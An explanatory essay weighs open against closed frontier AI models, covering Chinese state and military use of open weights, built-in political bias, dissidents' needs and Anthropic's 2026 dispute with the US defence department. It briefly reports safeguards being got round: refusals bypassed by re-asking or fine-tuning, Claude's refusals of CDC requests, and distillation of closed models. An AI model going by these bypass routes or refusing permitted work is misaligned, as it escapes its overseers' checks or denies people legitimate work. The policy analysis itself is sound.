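# Open or closed frontier AI: misuse by states and companies, and whether either is the lesser evil

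## What is the choice between open and closed AI, and why is it called a choice of evils?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. The company that trains one can make it open, by publishing it for anyone to download, or keep it closed, by holding it on its own servers and setting the terms of use. Supporters of closed models point out that criminals, armies and police states could download an open one. Supporters of open models reply that closure leaves a powerful tool with a few companies and with the governments that can give those companies orders. Someone who accepts both points faces a choice of evils, because either course leads to misuse. The question is then which course leads to less misuse, or to misuse that people can more easily survive and undo.

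The debate centres on two kinds of misuse. State political misuse is a government's use of AI to repress, surveil or manipulate people, or to take or keep power unlawfully. For example, a ministry might run a model over millions of private messages to find the organisers of the next protest. Corporate abuse is a company's use of its control over a model to exclude rivals, exploit customers or escape accountability. A developer might sell a start-up access to its model, watch which of the start-up's products did well, then cut off the access and launch a copy. Ordinary crime fits neither definition, but most of the measurements concern it because government testers have spent far more effort on hacking than on censorship or unfair dealing.

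### Weights, compute and the range of release

A model's weights are the very large set of numbers that training adjusts to improve its answers. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as the parameters that determine how a model prioritises different parts of its input, and so how it behaves. The weights are stored in files, which a developer can keep private or release. Anyone who has the weights and enough compute, meaning chips and the time to use them, can run the model without asking permission. They can also change its behaviour by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on examples they choose.

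Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places the ways of releasing a model on a spectrum. At one end, the developer reserves the model for its own staff. The next option is trusted access, where the developer admits only users it has checked. Anthropic did something similar with its Mythos model, which it withheld from the public because of the model's skill at hacking. A developer can also give access to anyone who pays, through an app or an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's servers. Most well-known American models are offered this way. All of these options count as closed, since the weights never leave the developer. Models with open weights can be downloaded by anyone. At the far end is full open source, where the developer also publishes the training data and code, so that others can study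 how the model was made and rebuild it.

Fully open-source AI is rare. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checks sixteen notable "open" releases against the definition maintained by the Open Source Initiative. None included the account of its training data that the definition requires. Mozilla does point to a Swiss public consortium that published the weights, data and training code of a national model. Nearly everything else that people call open AI is more accurately called "open-weight". The missing parts matter a good deal to a scientist who wants to reproduce a model, but much less to someone who only wants to use or adapt it. Özcan and colleagues therefore treat access to the weights as the thing governments should worry about.

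A model can move from closed towards open within weeks. The Chinese company Moonshot put Kimi K3 on sale on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights on 27 July, which would let companies and governments customise the model and run it on their own systems, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In August, another Chinese developer, Z.ai, announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model could find and exploit security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai could have extended the pause or made it permanent, but it lost that option once the two weeks ended.

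### What publishing the weights changes

Before a developer publishes a model's weights, it can monitor how people use the model, update its filters, cut off a user or shut the model down. Zhang places the important boundary in the spectrum at publication because the developer can do none of this afterwards. People can copy the files, alter them, share them and run them on machines the developer will never see. Publication is also irreversible, unlike selling access, which a company can stop.

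Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a downloaded copy keeps that training, but it is a weak safeguard. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities, examined two leading open models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a hacking task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. A user who has the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached a similar view of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. CAISI (2026) thought the model was possibly harder to trick with clever prompts than other Chinese open models, but added that anyone who hosts an open model can get round its safeguards anyway.

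Licences are an even weaker barrier. Meta's terms for its open-weight models forbade military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway. Özcan and colleagues cite this case to show how little a licence can enforce. They also point out that users who fine-tune a model for a harmless task can accidentally weaken its safety training, and that standard tests often miss the damage.

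Many users want the developer to lose this control. According to AISI, a hospital or a ministry can run an open model without sending its data to the developer, adapt it to a narrow task, and build on it for years knowing that no provider can change or retire it. Some safety research also needs the weights. Publishing them removes the gatekeeper who decides who may use a model, on what terms, and when access ends. Whether that seems good or bad depends on what one thinks the gatekeeper would have done.

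Publishing a model does not give people the computing power to run it. The largest open models have about a trillion weights or more, and at one byte each, a trillion weights fill a terabyte of memory, which is more than a laptop can hold. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, the cost of computing and infrastructure was the obstacle named most often, at 27%. According to Mozilla in September 2026, the best model that runs on a single server scored ten points below the leader on a common index of ability, and the best that runs on a single graphics chip was twenty-three points below. Smaller models do improve quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by a research institute that tracks AI progress, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer chips match the frontier within a year or less.

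Users also don't have to own the machines. Cloud companies rent out open models by the request, and AISI's figures suggest that a serious hacking attempt costs little. At advertised prices, a long attempt to break into a simulated company network cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's closed Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A cloud company can monitor its customers, but a customer who objects can run the same weights elsewhere. Compute therefore limits how many copies of a model someone can run at once, which matters to a government that wants to read everyone's mail but does little to stop a single intruder.

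### How far open models trail closed ones

Closing the frontier would settle most of the question for a decade if open models lagged by ten years, but none of it if they did not lag at all. AISI treats the lag as time to prepare, when defenders with access to the best closed systems may find and fix weaknesses before everyone has the same abilities without the safeguards.

Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged behind closed ones in general ability by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available, as scored on an index that combines many tests, and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times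 from resampled data, and it leniently counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. The lag grew to six months when Epoch required a higher score outright. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

In July 2026, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, down from the six to ten months it measured in 2025. GLM-5.2, an open model published in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short security tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, which needs long planning, it got about as far as a closed model nearly seven months older, though AISI regards this as weaker evidence. Later that July, AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber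 Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the leading models. On average it reached step 17 of 32 in the network attack, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. On a set of 41 known browser flaws, it never achieved full control of the target, while the leading models did so in about half of the cases.

Open models were still several months behind closed ones in hacking ability in the autumn. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. The newest official comparison is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from December. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November, matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks, and AISI judged that the gap had "broadly held". But in the spring of 2026 closed models had made some of the largest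 jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen, and by the end of the year an open model had reached a similar level.

Some estimates are larger. In the spring, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, may explain part of the difference. The gap was four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on private tests. Epoch's researchers suspect that developers of open models tune them harder to the public tests. They also note that the leading closed laboratories do not always release their best models, so outsiders cannot score them. Both effects make the gap look smaller, so the true gap is probably larger than the headline figures.

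The measured lag also depends on the date. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind on 4 November, the day its weights came out, and 93 days behind on 3 December. The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, then drops. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December. Together, these estimates suggest that keeping the frontier closed delays a given ability's arrival in open models by roughly three to ten months, provided that the companies behind the best open models keep publishing them.

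### How the dilemma took shape

The debate over open AI predates today's frontier models. OpenAI's founding announcement, which promised openness, prompted a round of essays on whether AI should be open. Krakovna (2016) surveyed the debate in *Clopen AI* and thought many people were justifiably afraid of concentrating in a few hands the power to create a general AI and determine its values. Krakovna asked which aspects of the work should be open and which closed, and drew on a paper by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom that was published in a journal the following year.

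Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, distinguished openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, and did not expect these to have the same effects. In the short term, more openness looked mostly good for society. In the longer term, openness about safety measures and goals still looked good, but openness about code and science, and perhaps about capability, was more worrying because it could make the race between developers closer. When everyone has the same code and science, nobody is far enough ahead to spend months on safety without being overtaken. Openness could therefore make it more likely that the winner is a developer that skips every precaution that costs time or performance. Bostrom also warned that the overall judgment may depend on whether the aim is to benefit the present generation or everyone who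 will ever live.

The dispute is now mainly about trained weights, which that paper's abstract does not list separately. Most later critics also worry about what strangers will do with the finished model, whereas the danger the paper describes is that openness could make developers rush.

The choice took its two-sided form when chatbots arrived. A 2023 forum essay responded to a podcast in which Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and the interviewer Rob Wiblin had worried about open-source AI as if closed development were the only sensible alternative. The essay argued that open release raises the risk of catastrophe, because irresponsible people can get powerful systems and cause disasters by malice or accident, and that closed control raises the risk of dystopia, because the few who hold the systems can use them to rule everybody else. Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology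 industry, and Daniel Schmachtenberger, who writes on threats to civilisation, had compared humanity's position to a bowling alley with catastrophe in one gutter and dystopia in the other. The essay borrowed this comparison and proposed a safe middle course called "regulated source", under which approved organisations would share the technology among themselves.

### The argument, and who is choosing

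The choice of evils is what remains of the bowling alley when someone takes away the lane. As an argument it has four premises:

1. If developers publish the weights of frontier models, people will misuse them.
2. If developers keep the weights, then they, or the governments that can compel them, will misuse that control.
3. There is no third option.
4. One can rank the harms of the two courses.

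Add the ordinary rule that one should prefer the lesser harm, and it follows that the world should pick whichever course ranks lower.

The two claims about misuse are easy to accept but prove little by themselves, since people misuse every general technology. The choice depends on how much misuse there is, who is responsible, and how much worse it is than with the tools they already had, which researchers call marginal risk. Even then, people can draw opposite conclusions from the same case. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, and its chief, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the critic Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics within a week, which is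 too fast for a hospital to match.

The claim that there is no third option seems false, given the range of release described above. Özcan and colleagues reject the binary and want openness to depend on demonstrated safety. Zhang concedes that the binary is "reductive" but keeps it because developers do face a yes-or-no decision about making weights public. This argument has some force, since publishing weights is the only step along the range that cannot be reversed. But it still leaves developers many options short of that step. It is harder to say whether any developer could keep to one of them while rivals publish their weights.

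Ranking the two evils requires a common scale for comparing a wave of cyberattacks with a government that nobody can vote out. If no such scale exists, neither is the lesser evil.

All four premises also leave out who is choosing, as though one person decided for the whole world. Releasing a model can have very different consequences depending on which company does it. Amazon published Ergo on 1 December 2026. On the scale that Raschka used, Ergo scored 323, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone could already download, scored 337. If Amazon had kept Ergo closed, a person looking for the strongest open model would have lost nothing, at least by that score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368, so if Anthropic published its weights, it would give everyone a model that no open model could match.

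A government can bind only the companies within its reach, so an American ban on open weights would leave Moonshot and Z.ai free to publish. Zhang notes that official bodies in Britain and the United States have recognised restrictions on open release as one of the strongest safeguards available, but that there is no clear procedure for imposing them. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models applies to certain closed models and, The Next Web reports, does not so far cover open ones. Only all the leading developers and their governments, acting together, could choose whether the frontier as a whole is open or closed, and they have no body through which to do it. A hospital or a small country's ministry, which trains no models, decides only which existing ones to depend on, and it may reasonably install an open model while wishing that nobody had published it.

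## How do states misuse open-weight models, and would closing them stop it?

Open models attract hospitals because they offer privacy and independence. They offer the same to a government office that handles military secrets or watches political opponents, since no outsider sees what the office asks and no company can end its access.

### Why a government wants the weights

China offers the best-documented example. Its government is intent on control, yet it lets companies give powerful models away. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, explain the official reasoning, drawing on two Chinese legal scholars, Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei. Beijing sees three problems with a foreign closed model: data leaves the country, officials cannot inspect the model, and its owner can cut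 off service at any time. A domestic closed model solves the first two but not the third. A ministry, bank or army unit needs the weights to run the model entirely offline, and to test and fine-tune it on classified data.

China's central government probably worries less about being cut off by a domestic company than everyone below it does. In *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Remler (2026) points out that Chinese law obliges companies to help the intelligence services and gives the authorities access to the parameters of generative models. Beijing could therefore demand a private copy of a closed model. A provincial police bureau has no such power, but it can download an open-weight model without asking anyone.

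China also has economic reasons for openness. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors in May 2026 that China had 5% of America's compute and was about two years behind as a result. Publishing the weights invites developers everywhere to improve Chinese models, and it lets Chinese chipmakers tune their hardware to run them. The companies also want customers. A product director at Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) said the company had to publish its models to enter the American market because Americans would not accept access to a Chinese company's servers. Cheung and Wang add that officials and scholars are now discussing limits on the most capable releases.

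Democratic governments see similar advantages. Meta's licence for its Llama models bans military use, but the company announced in November 2024 that American national security agencies would use them, as Fortune (2024) reported. The American military and its contractors have also shown significant interest in OpenAI's open-weight models, according to a note beside *The AI arms race's sneakiest tactic* (2026), a page from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

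### What China's military has done with open models

Meta made that announcement days after news broke that Chinese military researchers had already been using Llama. A team at the Academy of Military Sciences built ChatBIT, an assistant for collecting intelligence from public sources and answering military questions, by further training Llama-13B, which Meta had introduced in early 2023. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) reports that ChatBIT beat another Llama derivative on two standard measures. Both measures score an answer by how many words and phrases it shares with a reference answer, so a high score is weak evidence that an officer could rely on the model.

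The team behind ChatBIT did not say whether anyone had put it into service, according to OODA Loop. Tom's Hardware noted that the team had trained the model on only about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta dismissed the Llama version it used as outdated.

Other groups experimented with Llama 2. Researchers at AVIC, a state aircraft maker, had it choose the settings for jamming enemy radar while a second program made rapid adjustments. In a simulation, this raised the jamming success score by about 25–31%. Researchers at NORINCO, an arms maker, explored using it to direct simulated troops in training exercises. A study in the city of Yueqing considered how police could use such models to summarise incident reports and to search social media posts, surveillance transcripts and crime records for early warnings. Cheung puts the jamming and police work under a heading that describes the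 models as deployed, but the evidence shows only research in both cases.

DeepSeek's R1 model, published in January 2025, gave the Chinese military a strong domestic alternative. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, judged that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) had "very likely" adopted DeepSeek's models within months and was "likely" using them for intelligence. It based the second judgement on a defence contractor's claim to have supplied the PLA with a DeepSeek-based tool. FDD (2026), a think tank that campaigns for a hard line on China, goes further and describes DeepSeek as integral to the PLA's efforts to streamline military healthcare.

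Procurement records are better evidence than research papers because they come from offices that intend to buy something. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China, both under Republican chairmen, published a joint investigation that used such records. The notices below come from the summary in IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

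| Date of notice | Models named | What the military wanted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Z.ai's GLM | A model to run on an office network and adapt for local use |
| January 2026 | Qwen and DeepSeek | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax | Software development and AI agents on a network with no internet access |
| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Help with medical records and clinical decisions |
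| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek | "Intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" on a cyber training range |

These notices fit the motives Cheung and Wang describe, since several are for models that run locally or offline. But they record only what the military wanted to buy, and, as IANS points out, the committees named no real operation that involved DeepSeek.

Much of this activity, such as an army using DeepSeek to write up medical records, is also not political misuse by the state. The military cases show how easily a state can adopt an open model, and they understandably worry China's rivals, but they are poor evidence about repression.

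### Surveillance, censorship and influence

The most serious case of political misuse involves GoLaxy, a Beijing company. Leaked internal documents described a DeepSeek-powered system that built psychological profiles of people, generated fake personas that adapted to them, and ran targeted influence campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. According to Remler, the documents also showed GoLaxy working with military and intelligence clients, including the PLA unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan. This is much closer to a working system than anything in the Llama papers, although GoLaxy may have exaggerated its product's abilities in its own files.

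Remler also reports that SenseTime and iFLYTEK, which specialise in face and voice recognition, have used DeepSeek-R1 and other models to improve their products. Both firms make surveillance technology, so the link to state surveillance is plausible, but this does not show which police forces use the improved products or what the models added.

Other cases are harder to connect with open weights. A dataset leaked from a server linked to the Chinese company Baidu contained instructions for sorting online content into 38 categories for "public opinion monitoring services", with military, social and political content given the highest priority. This is strong evidence that someone in China was building automated censorship, but it doesn't show that the model doing the sorting had open weights. An Australian security firm traced Green Cicada, a network of thousands of social media accounts aimed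 at American audiences, to a researcher at Z.ai who was controlling the accounts with an AI system. That doesn't show that the system used an open-weight model either.

Censors do not need a Chinese model either. Chinese academics have built tests of how well a model can label text as safe or unsafe under Chinese regulations. DeepSeek-R1 did best, but OpenAI's closed GPT-4o, which was not designed for censorship, also scored highly. Remler attributes GPT-4o's result to biases in Chinese-language training data and in the design of the tests.

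The developer of a closed model, however, may notice misuse. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that it had banned an account linked to Chinese law enforcement after the user tried to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. The user's requests exposed what looked like a standing programme with thousands of coordinated accounts. In June 2025, OpenAI had described a similar operation by a group that used ChatGPT to write posts for TikTok, X, Reddit and Facebook. Remler thinks such operators mostly chose American systems because they were free and easy to use. If an operator runs DeepSeek on a private server instead, OpenAI cannot see the requests.

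Counting known cases can't establish which kind of model states misuse more, because misuse of closed models is easier to detect. Closed developers can search their own records for abuse and publish what they find, whereas misuse of a downloaded model usually comes to light through a leak, a procurement tender or a contractor who boasts about the work. OpenAI's bans suggest that keeping models closed helps investigators find operations, but they don't show that it prevents them, since a banned group can quickly switch to an open model.

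### Political bias that comes with the model

A state can also misuse an open model by shaping it before anyone downloads it. Chinese rules require generative AI to reflect "socialist core values" and to refuse to generate content that "subverts state power". Developers comply by filtering the training data and rewarding some answers over others during later training. If the model becomes popular abroad, people in other countries will be using a product shaped by Chinese censorship.

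CAISI, the American testing centre, measured this in two evaluations that Remler describes. It asked each model 190 questions in Chinese and English about China's history, politics and foreign relations, on subjects from the Tiananmen Square massacre to the lesser-known invasion of Vietnam in 1979. It scored each model by the percentage of Communist Party talking points that its answers reflected. CAISI ran the models on its own machines, so any bias it found had to be in the weights rather than in a filter in a company's app.

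DeepSeek-R1 scored 9.3% in Chinese, and an update four months later scored 25.7%. In English, the score rose from 0.9% to 15.9%. In a second evaluation, in December 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored around 25% and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B scored around 14%. The baseline models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, scored between 1.4% and 3.6%.

The bias is clearly real, and several times larger than in the American models. Remler adds that it grows with each new and better model, but these figures only weakly support a general trend. They show a sharp rise between two versions of R1, but the next two models came from other companies, and one scored well below the updated R1. The test also counts talking points in answers and doesn't measure whether readers come to believe them.

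A government that adopts an open-weight Chinese model can try to remove its political bias with the same kind of retraining that removes safety refusals. Outsiders can't do this to a closed model. Remler warns, however, that some biases may survive fine-tuning, especially those that arise unintentionally from patterns in the training data. Many users also won't try to remove them. Researchers found that a DeepSeek model offered through Microsoft's cloud service still followed the Chinese Communist Party's line on Taiwan and Tiananmen.

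Other users may not know that they are using a Chinese model. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee stress that a developer can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), reports that models derived from Chinese ones made up 63% of all new derivative models on Hugging Face in September 2025. In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of the site's downloads and American developers for 15.8%. The brief cautions that nobody has a full count of how people use open models, because people can run them anywhere, and a downloaded model may lead to a national service or never be used.

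### Standards and dependence

Some Chinese writers hope that popular models will spread rules as well as opinions. Zhang Huibin argues that countries which receive open models as a public good will "naturally accept" the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. Zhang calls this "using technology to carry rules" and considers it more persuasive than exporting the rules alone. The House committees quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who write about combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", which would make it hard for customers to leave.

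Model weights alone create little dependence on their developer, because a country that has downloaded them can copy them, run them on its own machines and keep them for ever. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, therefore looks for the source of dependence in what surrounds the weights, such as chips, cloud services, trained engineers and above all the next release, which only the original developer can supply. China gained influence through Huawei's telephone networks in much the same way, by supplying equipment that other countries could no longer do without. American officials feared that the equipment contained backdoors for spying, but Sharma notes that no one has publicly confirmed a case in which a state used one.

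Signs of a similar dependence on Chinese AI are visible. When DeepSeek released a new model in the spring of 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on their hardware the same day. In 2025, Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system running DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. So far, though, the dependence is shallow, because governments can change suppliers quickly. Sharma reports that moving a Chinese model onto American chips takes days, and that South-East Asia's main regional models deliberately mix Chinese and American foundations.

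Closing Chinese models would probably reduce their reach, but it would give Beijing more control over the foreigners who kept using them. Those users would have to send their questions to servers run by Chinese companies, which could alter the answers, hand over the data or end the service. Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race*, a response to the ChatBIT affair, warned that limiting American open models would hand much of the world market to China. If so, the Chinese models in which CAISI measured bias would have fewer competitors.

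### The secret model

In a July 2026 statement, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a reason to think that openness makes little difference to the worst state misuse. His greater fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build models more powerful than America's and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people with unprecedented thoroughness. He calls it "irrelevant" whether that government publishes the models. The most dangerous model, in his view, might be one that developers train in secret and give only to the PLA, for its drones, and to the Ministry of State Security, for surveillance. His lesser fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open weights may well be riskier in this case, because nobody can monitor or withdraw them.

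The argument about the secret model seems sound as an account of what China could do. Chinese laboratories can train models a few months behind the American frontier, and the government can compel them to hand those models over, so it does not need openly released ones. Even the oldest procurement notice is consistent with this. The military asked for a GLM model in October 2024, in a year when Z.ai still kept its flagship closed, so it may have expected a private copy.

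Closing American models would not have shut out Chinese military researchers either. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026), a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, found that researchers had trained domestic systems on the outputs of closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, a technique called distillation. Distillation can help even when secrecy rules out using an outside model directly. In one paper, researchers from PLA Unit 96941, which works on military intelligence and cyberwarfare, considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. According to Aaj TV's *Chinese military used US AI models to train defence systems*, which carried further details of the review, they had GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then trained a domestic model on the summaries and ran it entirely inside military networks.

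Distillation is less useful than having the weights. The student model learns from a sample of the teacher's answers, and the teacher's developer can block accounts that request suspiciously many. Amodei accepts that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones but denies that it can make them equal or better. Anthropic therefore wants governments to restrict China's supply of chips, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, but it does not ask them to ban open weights.

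But even if the worst case does not depend on openness, ordinary cases still might. GoLaxy, a contractor, built its system on a model that someone else had trained and given away. It might have bought access to a closed Chinese model instead, but it would have had to pay and leave a record with the supplier. More importantly, the argument assumes a government that can train a frontier model, and most governments cannot.

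### Governments that cannot train their own

A poorer authoritarian state has three main ways to obtain a capable model. It can pay for access to a closed one, but the developer may see what it is doing and stop it. It can buy a complete surveillance system from abroad, and Remler notes that China already exports these. Or it can download an open model. Just Security points out that training costs so much that many countries can take part in AI only through open models. This is usually an argument in favour of open models, but it also means that the interior ministries of authoritarian states can get them.

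Open weights help such a state because the supplier can't see how the model is used or block that use. Malaysian officials described Chinese open models as "something you can control", and Sharma considers control and low cost reasonable grounds for adopting them. A government that meant to spy on its opposition would also value control and low cost.

The cost of computing power offers limited protection against misuse by states. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights changes little, because most people lack the computing power to use the largest models on a scale that could threaten China's security. That may be true of threats to China, but a government needs much less computing power to monitor its own citizens. If ten million people each send 30 messages a day, and a message averages 20 tokens (the fragments of words that a model processes), they produce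 six billion tokens a day. At an assumed price of 20 cents per million tokens, processing them all once would cost $1,200 a day, or about $440,000 a year. Longer instructions or a larger model might raise the cost tenfold, but many interior ministries could still afford it.

The ministry would also have to get hold of the messages, and a language model would not help much with that. The ministry would need the cooperation of telephone companies, spyware, or a law that forces messaging services to open their records. Open weights are therefore most useful to governments that already collect more than their officials can read. A state with a good enough model needs far fewer people to go through what it gathers than East Germany's secret police did.

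There is little public evidence that smaller states are doing this. The documented cases above are almost all Chinese, which may reflect where American researchers look. Even Remler, who sees grave risks in Chinese open models, says only that misuse by small and medium-sized authoritarian states for biological weapons needs further study. The argument that open models strengthen poorer police states is a reasonable prediction that still needs evidence from these states.

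If every leading developer kept its weights closed, these governments would have to buy access from a developer or use older open models, which developers can't withdraw. An American developer might refuse to sell to them, but a Chinese one might agree, which would give it influence over them. If only American companies closed their models, very little would change, because the strongest open models are already Chinese.

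### What dissidents would lose

People whom such governments watch can download the same files. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, 2026), Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation (HRF) imagines an activist in Iran, India or Thailand who has one night to plan a protest and needs AI to finish in time. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, her plans sit on a company's servers, where a government can request them and a spy or rogue employee can steal them. Closed services also usually require a credit card from a trusted bank, which excludes billions of people. Running an open model on her own laptop avoids these problems.

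Gladstein has spent two years helping civil liberties groups use AI, and HRF worked with dozens of prominent campaigners in the past year. Activists have built online museums about political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents, tools for organising protests more securely, and ways to communicate when the internet goes down. These examples come from an advocate's experience and do not show how many activists used open models or whether the tools protected anyone.

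The essay also concedes that the small open models a phone can run "aren't powerful enough to run the personal agents that activists need", and Gladstein describes running AI on one's own device as still in its early stages. A laptop can do more but cannot hold the largest open models. For now, the activist gets a weaker model than the ministry does from the same open release. Her position should improve as small models catch up, though the ministry's models will also have improved by then.

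An activist whose phone lacks the memory for a larger model can use one remotely. In a BBC interview published by HRF, Gladstein recommends services such as Maple and Tinfoil, which run open models on remote machines and use encryption to keep the user's questions private. She needs an internet connection to use them and has to trust their encryption. Neither a remote service nor a model on her phone helps if the police have put spyware on her device, or if they seize it while it is unlocked.

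Despite these limits, open models give a dissident a different kind of benefit than they give a state. A powerful government that lost access to them could train its own model, order a company to hand one over, or buy one. A dissident can do none of these things. She could still use a closed service based in a country whose government has no quarrel with her, and many dissidents will find that safe enough. But she would have to trust the company and every government that can give it orders, and she could not check what either did with her questions.

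She also inherits whatever the developer built into the model. HRF has observed that Chinese models dominate much of the open-weight field, so many dissidents rely on models trained under the party's rules. The dangers include insecure code as well as slanted history. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a request mentioned subjects that the party probably considers sensitive. An activist who asked it to build an app for the families of political prisoners might get a less secure app because the request mentioned them. HRF welcomed new open models from Meta and Nvidia as an alternative. If American companies stopped publishing open models, activists would depend even more on Chinese ones.

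## How do states misuse closed models?

A government with power over a closed model's developer can misuse the model by buying it for its own use and pressing for fewer limits, demanding other users' records, or ordering the company to cut off people's access. A hostile foreign government can't give the company orders, but its agents can open accounts under false names. In 2026, two clashes between Anthropic and the Trump administration left an unusually full public record of how an elected government uses its power over a developer.

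### When the government is the customer

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Since March 2025, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has had a special version called Claude Gov. According to undisputed facts in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic's terms let the department use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, mount cyberattacks and collect some kinds of intelligence. They ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine attacks people without a human decision.

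In the autumn of 2025, the department asked Anthropic to drop every limit and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its head, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. He also said that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law did not satisfy him. For example, an agency may be able to buy Americans' location and browsing records legally from data brokers and have a model read all of them, which its analysts could never do.

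Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which shuts a company out of military systems as a possible source of spying or sabotage. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. It was hard to reconcile calling Claude a security risk with forcing Anthropic to supply it to the military.

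Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. In March, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the department's chief information officer gave its offices at most 180 days to remove Claude.

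The court record shows only that the department wanted no supplier to have a say, not that it planned mass surveillance of Americans. But the undisputed facts weaken the usual case for closed models, which is that the developer can refuse a request, log what users do and cut off an abuser. Claude Gov gave prompts risk scores, but Anthropic couldn't see them, and the monitoring couldn't block anything. Anthropic also couldn't observe how the department used the model, and could enforce its terms only through a contract. Claude's training might still have led it to decline some requests. In 2025 the commercial version declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic then helped the agency get past the refusals.

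### The supplier that said yes

OpenAI announced a deal with the department on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists red lines that include mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, much the same limits Anthropic had refused to drop. Briefly's *OpenAI shares its contract language and 'red lines'* quotes OpenAI as saying that it runs the models in the cloud, keeps full discretion over its safety systems, and has staff with security clearance "in the loop". If these controls work as described, OpenAI has a better chance of noticing a breach than Anthropic had.

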